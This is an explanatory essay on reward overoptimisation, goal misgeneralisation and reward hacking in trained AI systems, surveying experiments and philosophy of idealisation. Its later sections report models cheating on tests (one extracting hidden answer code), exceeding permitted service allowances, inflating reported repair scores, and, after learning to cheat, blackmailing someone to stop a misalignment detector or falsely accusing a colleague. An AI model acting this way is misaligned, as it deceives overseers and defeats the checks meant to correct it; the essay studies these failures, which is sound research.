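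In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure when overoptimization happens. Human labels would have been too expensive, because fitting a curve takes many measurements, and each needs many labels when the differences in quality are small. They instead took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an earlier system, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the gold reward model.

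Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

They did this by two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

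KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

These formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. For example, α might be 1 and β 0.1 for best-of-n sampling.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
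|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 5, and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is 10. At that point, the search produces answers no better than the first one the model would have written. The last two rows only illustrate the formula, since Gao and colleagues tested no more than 60,000 answers. With a worse proxy, the score would peak within that range. If β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers.

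The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula on later data, and it cannot be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A larger language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

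Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so d is a poor way to compare the two. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings they used.

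### Why the gold score falls

Errors in the proxy do not always make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. If the proxy scores an answer 4 points above average, its gold score will on average be 2 points above average. A wider search will therefore still find better answers, though the gold score will rise less than the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the errors must break these assumptions, for example by being rare but enormous, as in Turner and Baker's objection to searching for high grades, or by getting worse as the search moves away from the training data.

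Gao and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the fall. For example, if longer answers are nearly always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, and the proxy keeps rewarding the extra length even though it has stopped helping. They had seen models trained this way write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

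One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy used here was one of the smaller ones, with 12 million parameters. From 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy scored the tornado answer much higher than the sponge, but the gold model gave it −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

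The gold model therefore scored the pothole higher than the sponge. One riddle is weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues say that results for individual questions are much less regular than the averages. But it is a reminder that the gold model counts as the true reward only because the researchers chose to treat it that way. The hidden function in Atari is the game's actual score, while here it is another model's imperfect estimate of what people like.

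### Proxies that leave features out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a simpler error in the proxy. The true utility function depends on n features of the world, but the proxy depends on only k of them. Utility increases with each feature, but resources are limited, so the agent eventually can increase one feature only by reducing another.

In their example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The company can easily measure revenue and, with more effort, engagement, so it tells the system to maximise the sum of those two. Suppose diversity and well-being start high and no feature can fall below zero.

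| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy's maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true utility rises and then falls below where it started, as in the experiments with gold reward models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature outside the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. This result is a precise version of Russell's remark about systems pushing neglected variables to extremes.

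They also give a condition under which optimising any such proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or terrible, and at least one neglected feature must be able to fall far enough.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. He considers a world with two features, happiness and beauty, where the true utility is their sum and the proxy is happiness alone. The possible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. Maximising happiness leads to a state worth about 4.25. If both features start at 3, the total falls from 6. If both start at 2, the condition is still met, but the total rises from 4 because beauty cannot fall far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility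 function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail under those too.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some feature that the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. An agent that settles on the proxy's best state will then leave us worse off than we are now. Beauty meets this condition when both features start at 3 but not when they start at 2. The condition requires only a ranking of states, so it avoids some of the doubts about whether people's values have exact numbers. But it doesn't specify how soon the decline begins, which the experiments measure.

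The theory and the experiments also describe different failures. The recommendation system has no measure of diversity and takes resources away from it. The proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments received the full text of each answer but had learned to weigh some of the words wrongly. The similar curves suggest a connection, but the theorems do not explain why a reward model's errors grow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. At the start of the example, an extra unit of the resource budget increases revenue by about 0.5 and diversity by only about 0.07, so pursuing revenue makes sense. When all four features reach 5, an extra unit is worth the same in each, and the company should stop. Their proof assumes that the system doesn't waste resources and that people can update the proxy often enough.

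As Neth points out, it also assumes that people can measure every feature and how much it matters, and if they could, they might not need a proxy. He considers stopping the system when things get worse. This requires much less knowledge, but the harm may be delayed or have several possible causes, and the system has to let people stop it. Gao and colleagues could see exactly when to stop because they had the gold score.

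### Later work on the curves

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing formula for data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, from a different model family. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tested them with up to 8,192 answers to each question, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

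Their theory treats the quality of each answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the judge can have seen at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the quality of any others. The best of a large number of draws is only slightly better than the best of a much smaller number, which gives a ceiling on the average improvement. If all the answers are relevant to the question, the ceiling is:

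σ√(2 log(1 + 2M))

With 600 comparisons, this ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it is 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises it by a little over a third. Staying within a KL divergence of K from the starting model imposes another ceiling, σ√(2K), which is proportional to d and matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Developers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller K would waste some of the data and a larger one would risk overoptimisation. The theory does not explain the later fall in the curves, since both ceilings level off without falling.

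The highest gold scores closely followed a straight line in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this line accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation and a line in log M accounted for 99.0 per cent, and a statistical test did not distinguish the two fits. The evidence for √(log M) is stronger for the larger proxies. The experiments clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to the amount of data or to its square root.

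The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline under direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into k rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score, if each round behaves like the first. They expected this to fail for large k.

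The true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so choosing from more of them never makes the expected result worse. The paper also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which the true reward rises steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. Gao and colleagues' formulas therefore describe the proxies they trained, and a new kind of proxy would need its own measurements.

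### How well simulated judges stand in for people

Researchers usually defend a gold model on the grounds that it is much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which simulates repeated rounds of feedback and training, gives this reason for using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a small model imitating a large one to a large model imitating the even larger "reward model" in a person's head. The comparison is reasonable in terms of size, but people also differ from a gold model in how they judge.

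Gao and colleagues' judge is always consistent. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for learning from preferences, describes such perfect answers as unrealistic and instead simulates teachers that are irrational in various ways. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with a judge that chose randomly but was more likely to pick the better answer when the difference in gold score was larger. About a third of its 300,000 answers differed from the consistent judge's. The highest gold scores still followed the same trend, though less closely.

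This is good news about random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias does not. If a judge always favours longer answers, more data will only increase the learner's confidence that length is good. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used language models as simulated judges and found that they agreed well with people and shared some of their biases, such as a preference for long answers and lists. But the simulated judges also had biases that people did not, and the comparison relied on only 13 crowdworkers.

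People may also value something as a means, and a learner may mistake it for an end. In Enduro, people helped the agent by giving it credit for catching up with the next car. But a judge who approves when a character picks up a key, because keys open doors, might teach an agent to collect keys and ignore the doors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that in one simple example, a judge who scores states by what they lead to causes a standard learner to choose the worst possible behaviour. Even a slight confusion between means and ends can be enough. A simulated judge whose answers come from the true reward never makes this mistake.

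A gold model's scoring is also fixed. The language model can find answers that the gold model overrates, but it cannot change how the gold model scores the next answer. A person might change her mind over a long conversation, for good reasons or because the system has manipulated her. These experiments therefore leave out one of the main difficulties of value learning, that an agent can influence what it learns. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

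Their largest concern is the gap between what people choose and what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People compared clips of the hand and preferred those that seemed to show a successful grasp. A gold model trained on such choices would also score the trick highly, so an experiment that treated its scores as the truth would count the hand as a success.

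Few studies have tested the curves without a gold model. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier work used synthetic judges because people are expensive and cannot supply scores continuously during training. The paper instead compared answers from different stages of training and converted the win rates into Elo ratings. *RePO* (2025) used win rates judged by GPT-4, which replaces the gold model with another model.

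The closest comparisons between simulated and human judges suggest that simulated judges are useful for finding general patterns but less reliable for choosing exact settings. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the two kinds of judge usually led to similar results, though each clearly did better in some cases. *AlpacaFarm* found that the best training settings for simulated feedback differed from those for human feedback. A developer who used a gold model to decide how long to train might therefore stop at the wrong point for the system's users.

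## Trained models that miss a correctly specified objective

In the experiments with hidden rewards, agents went wrong because the reward they had learned differed from the true one. A neural network can also go wrong when developers train it on a reward that is correct in every training situation. The training algorithm uses the reward function to set the network's parameters, but the network itself is not given the function. Its parameters may lead it to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward during training.

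### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. A bottle cap holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching. Most image classifiers don't search either. However, a network could learn to compare possible plans and choose the one that scores best on an objective stored inside it.

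If the trained network is itself an optimiser, there are two optimisers. The base optimiser is the training algorithm, which adjusts the network to score well on the base objective, such as a reward. The network, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, chooses its actions using its own mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that scored well.

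The alignment problem has two parts. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Researchers can study inner alignment alone by assuming the base objective is already right.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and in training all the doors are red and nothing else is. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the second agent will skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

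The diamond maximizer avoids this problem by assumption, because its utility function is part of its program. Programmers cannot write a utility function into a trained network. They can only reward behaviour and hope the network learns the goal they had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues, like Soares, point to evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making it their goal, but they offer this only as an analogy.

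### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

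The agent usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It could still avoid enemies and jump over obstacles, so its abilities had carried over to the new levels but its goal had not. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. The reward function was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

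An agent's score can also overstate how well it has learned the objective. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, so the trained agent was apparently hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall for the rest of the game with the coin in view behind it.

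Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. This is encouraging, but they knew which feature to vary because they had chosen it. Developers of a real system would have to guess which of the many features that never changed in training might matter later.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the agent look for alternative goals. Their program examined 50 test levels without receiving any reward and proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the first, further training on it raised the success rate to 72 per cent. An agent that maximised the average of the two without asking a person got the coin 65 per cent of the time. Like the robot in the off-switch game, this agent does not assume it already knows the right goal. However,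 the researchers were promoting a proprietary algorithm and tested it on only one game.

### Correct rewards that leave the goal open

Langosco and colleagues give two further examples, in which the failure has different causes. In the first, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way. This is a mistake if the designers cared about lines, but not if they cared about yellow things. The reward was correct in training for both goals, so the agent could not tell from it which one the designers meant. The diamond maximizer faced a similar question when it discovered that some carbon atoms had extra neutrons.

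In the second, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The agent may have learned to pursue keys because they were easier to find than open chests and almost as good a guide to future reward.

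An agent can learn an imperfect stand-in for the goal. In another maze, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner. The agent still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in a language model, without any reinforcement learning. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, received instructions to answer once all the values were known, along with ten examples of a computer working out sums such as j + o − 6. In every example, the computer requested the values of exactly two unknown letters before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but for 6 + 2 it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only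 after a reply. It could do the arithmetic, but it had apparently learned to produce at least one question first.

An agent can also create the new situation itself. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters nearby, so collecting shields was useful. In games of 200 steps, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, leaving apples behind. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had gained experience with the monsters gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps.

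One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed this partner too and did much worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though it could observe its reward becoming more and more negative. The reward-seeking agents in theories of wireheading would have used this information immediately. Training on a reward therefore does not necessarily produce an agent that seeks reward.

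These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The partner-following agent is stronger evidence on this point because another team had built it for a different purpose.

### Verifiable rewards and flawed tests

A game's designers can usually say exactly what counts as winning. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, developers of language models use verifiable rewards for mathematics and programming. These are similar to a game's winning conditions, and they leave no learned reward model to overoptimise. But the program that computes the reward can check only what somebody wrote into it, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

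OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how hard it is to write good checks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code that contains it, and must write a fix that passes every test in a set it cannot see. When OpenAI compiled the problems in 2024, three experts reviewed each one to remove unfair tests.

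OpenAI later audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. In one, they required a function called get_annotation, although the description never mentioned that name.
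- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. In one, the original programmer had repaired three faults at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16 per cent of the full 500 were faulty even after the earlier review.

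SWE-bench Verified is used to evaluate models, but developers use the same kind of test as a training reward. To pass an unfairly narrow test, a model has to guess or remember what the test's author had in mind, because better programming won't help. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a required detail from the software's release notes. All the models that OpenAI checked for prior exposure had seen at least some of the problems or solutions during training.

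### When passing the test means cheating

Tests can also pass work that should fail. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids as cheating, and Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

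METR's estimate depends mainly on what it does with these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol did the same things in all three rows. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest because each row reflects a different interpretation of what the tasks required. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

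The result does not show that training caused the cheating. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

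### Experiments with rewards that pay for breaking rules

To find out what training contributes, researchers need to know exactly which behaviour the reward favours. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which an agent can do the job within the rules but can always earn more by breaking them. The instructions state the rules. If V is the task reward, the tasks satisfy:

max V within the rules < max V outside the rules

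Suppose an agent has ten jobs and gets a reward of 0.1 for each one it finishes. It can finish six with the computing services it has permission to use, or nine if it exceeds its allowance. The reward accurately measures how much work the agent does, but the agent gets 0.9 for breaking the rules and at most 0.6 for following them.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on tasks of this kind. On a task where it could make extra requests to an outside service, the model learned to do more real work but also exceeded its allowance much more often. On a task where the reward came from a report about software repairs, the reported score approached its maximum while the actual repairs got worse. Training also produced violations on some tasks where the model had shown none before.

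A model can learn to break rules even when only a minority of its training tasks reward it for doing so. In one experiment, such tasks made up 25 per cent of the training mixture. After 128 updates, the model broke the rules profitably in 97.9 per cent of its attempts at the outside-service task.

Shen also tried subtracting a fixed penalty, λ, whenever the agent broke a rule at any point. The best course of action is then to obey the rules if:

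λ > (best reward outside the rules) − (best reward within them)

In the example with ten jobs, λ has to be more than 0.3. Shen set it to 1, which would reduce the reward for finishing nine jobs to −0.1. The penalty improved both the model's work and its obedience. On 32 new tasks where the required evidence changed during the task, a model trained with the penalty on other tasks finished safely 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for a model trained without it. Both models completed all the work. When a model had already learned to break the rules, the penalty only partly reversed the habit.

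The model without the penalty learned the behavior that was rewarded, so this is mainly a failure of outer alignment. The penalty corrected the reward only because Shen had designed the tasks so that a program could detect every violation. Developers whose tests can be exploited often do not know it. The penalty is also the same for one violation as for fifty, so an agent that has broken one rule receives no further penalty for breaking others.

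### What else a model learns from cheating

A model that learns to exploit its reward may also change in ways that were not rewarded. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The prompt included hints on how to do this. After 24 training steps on these problems, versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

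Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. In one, the model found out that a system for detecting misaligned AI was about to come into use and could blackmail someone to stop it. In another, it could expand its own role at a trading firm by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the law. Misaligned behaviour increased as models learned to cheat, but not in models that never learned to. The reward had not favoured blackmail or false accusations, so someone inspecting only the reward would not have predicted them.

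The effect depended on how the prompt described the cheating. In some runs, the prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that exploiting them was acceptable. Those models still learned to cheat, but afterwards they were about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny say that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested, so it may not work everywhere. Where it does work, models given the same reward for the same behaviour can learn very different things from it.

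Jose and Stastny also tried to plant the idea before training began, by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploiting rewards as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. Marks and colleagues, among others, have used similar documents to deliberately create misaligned models for research. A planted belief or goal is useful for the same reason as a hidden reward function.

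The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke favourably of exploiting rewards, approved of its own cheating and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined measure of misalignment, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents or inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

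In another test, the documents linked cheating with particular ethical opinions that the model had not associated with it before, and this time the model adopted those opinions after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but may fail to override an existing one, such as that between cheating and bad character. In both tests the model appeared to have accepted the planted belief, so questioning the model did not reveal how it would respond to later training. Jose and Stastny tested only one model at this scale, and the documents made it somewhat more willing to interfere with monitoring even before it learned to cheat.

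### Whether a trained network has an inner goal

The division between outer and inner alignment may misdescribe trained networks, because it compares the base objective with an objective inside the network, and the network may not have one. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many networks will not be optimisers. One can always invent an objective that such a network maximises, as with the rational reading of the dieter, but this explains nothing. They also assume that a network which searches through plans will have a coherent objective, and say this assumption needs more work.

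The CoinRun agent shows why the objection is serious. It had an actor, which chose what to do, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow, and both learned from the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. When they changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an agent seeking the positions the critic valued most would have stopped there. The actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

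So the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. The question of which was the agent's real objective may have no good answer. The shield-collecting agent is also hard to describe as having a single objective, since it collected too many shields but did not ignore apples. Turner's view that values are a collection of learned drives seems to fit both agents better.

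Defenders of the division can reply that goal misgeneralisation does not depend on an inner objective, because Shah and colleagues define it entirely by behaviour. They count a model as capable of a task if slight adjustment would make it do the task well, and they count its behaviour as consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without adjustment. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of what its designers intended but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. Gopher meets this definition when it outputs a request for the value of 6.

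Langosco and colleagues offer another test, based only on behaviour. They calculate whether an agent's path more likely came from pursuing a goal or from following a fixed rule for each situation. In a simple grid world, an agent that went directly to where its goal used to be had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, compared with only 7 per cent for an agent that wandered at random until it came across a memorised route. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that their experiments do not show that any network had become a mesa-optimiser.

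This reply is consistent with the experimental findings, but it gives up much of what made the idea of an inner objective useful. If a network chose its actions by searching for the best score on a stored objective, finding that objective would help predict what the network would do in untested situations. A behavioural goal describes only what the network does in the situation where it was observed. Shah and colleagues accept that the same model can have different goals in different situations, and that their framework does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal.

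Inoculation prompting shows another difficulty with solving the two problems separately. Jose and Stastny kept the reward the same and changed only how the prompt described it, yet the resulting models behaved very differently outside the training tasks. A developer who perfected the reward before turning to the network would have missed this, because what the model learned depended on the reward and the prompt together.

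## When a result from a simplified setting can justify a design choice

In all these cases, researchers assumed something false, such as a utility function written down in full, and drew conclusions about systems that people might build. Physicists do this too when they treat the Earth as a point to calculate its orbit, or treat a gas as if its particles took up no room and never attracted one another. Some idealisations have misled physicists, as Einstein's model of a static universe did, so philosophers of science have asked what makes an idealisation trustworthy.

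Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) found wide agreement among philosophers of science that idealisation is important but little agreement about what it is. Ernan McMullin gave an influential argument in 1985 that scientists may simplify a problem if they can gradually put the complications back. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added it, and his version reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved slowly.

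Weisberg took McMullin's answer to mean that scientists must eventually return to a complete description. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that nobody ever has a complete description. Sommerfeld, for example, still treated the proton as having no parts. Luo and Chua think it is enough to compare a model with a more realistic one and find where the two agree.

The weaker standard suits alignment research, because nobody has a complete description of what people value either. Researchers can still ask what happens to a result when the agent has several candidate utility functions, or one with errors. They can argue from a simplified setting to a real design in four ways, each of which depends on different conditions.

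### Necessity

One argument is that if nobody can solve a problem for an agent with a given utility function, nobody can solve it for an agent that has to learn one. A learning agent might receive decisive evidence about its goal on the first day and from then on be an agent with a known utility function. A method that works for every learning agent must therefore work in this case too. Unbounded analysis uses similar reasoning about computing power.

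However, designers may not need a method that works for every learning agent, because they might be able to keep theirs uncertain about its utility function. In the off-switch game, only an uncertain robot defers to a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who studied only robots with known utility functions might wrongly conclude that no robot would willingly defer to such a person.

Uncertainty helps only under some conditions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli note in *Conservative Agency* (2019) that assistance games need a correct description of the range of rewards the human might have. Carey's examples violate this assumption. According to the argument about fully updated deference, an agent that learns enough will also stop deferring, and the results about agents with known utility functions will then apply again.

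One can check whether an impossibility result carries over to agents that must learn their utility function by looking for a step in its proof that relies on the agent's certainty about its goal. Thornley's theorems about shutdown have no such step, so they carry over.

### Isolation

Researchers can also fix the objective so that a failure has fewer possible causes. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) quotes McMullin, who says Galileo studied complicated situations by "taking the causal lines separately and then combining them". To understand how a stone falls, one first works out what gravity does alone and then what the air does.

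In the CoinRun experiment, the reward for reaching the coin was correct, so a wrong reward could not explain why the agent ran past it. Developers with the same problem should therefore vary the training levels, as Langosco and colleagues did, instead of looking for a mistake in the reward.

Isolating a cause shows that it can produce a failure, but not how often it does so in real systems, where the reward may be wrong as well. Putting the causes back together can also be difficult. It is easy for a stone falling slowly through air. If v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the resistance of the air, the speed changes at this rate:

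dv/dt = g − μv

The air's effect is subtracted from gravity's, but in the experiments on inoculation prompting, the effect of rewarding cheating depended on the prompt. With two rewards and two prompts, researchers can look for such dependence by running all four combinations.

Luo and Chua point out that physicists sometimes cannot do even this, because they have made several interdependent assumptions and cannot remove them one at a time. The same may be true of an agent's goal and its model of the world. For example, a researcher who changes how the diamond maximizer describes atoms has to change its utility function too.

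### Modularity

A more ambitious argument is that researchers can work out now how an agent should pursue a goal, then plug in a learned utility function once one exists. This would be a strong reason to study given functions first. The argument works if the learned function is finished before the agent starts acting and is accurate about every outcome the agent might cause.

An agent that is still learning its utility function can interfere with the learning process, as Armstrong's agent and Everitt and Hutter's value learner did. Research on agents with a given utility function would not reveal these problems, because such agents have no evidence about their goals that they could avoid or tamper with.

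Even after learning ends, the agent may exploit errors in what was learned. In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a "SmartVault", a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. The SmartVault searches for actions that it predicts will produce camera footage people would approve of.

A system that guards a diamond might predict its video footage and people's judgements of that footage perfectly, but its search might still select a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, because the video would look the same. A designer who tested the search with a utility function that tracked the real diamond would have found nothing wrong, and improving the search would only make it better at finding such tricks.

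### The theorem of the second best

Economists met a similar problem in the 1950s. Under ideal conditions, an economy is efficient when the price of every good equals the cost of producing one more unit. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something prevents one of the conditions for efficiency from holding, the others are "in general, no longer desirable". The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) describes the shock of this result. Many economists had assumed that the government should bring prices into line with this cost in any market where it could, even if prices in other markets stayed out of line.

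Lipsey's *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) gives a numerical example with three goods that people value equally. Call them tea, coffee and bread. Suppose tea has a 10 per cent tax that nobody can remove. People then buy too little tea and too much of everything else. A small tax on coffee partly corrects this by moving some spending back to tea, but it also makes people buy too much bread.

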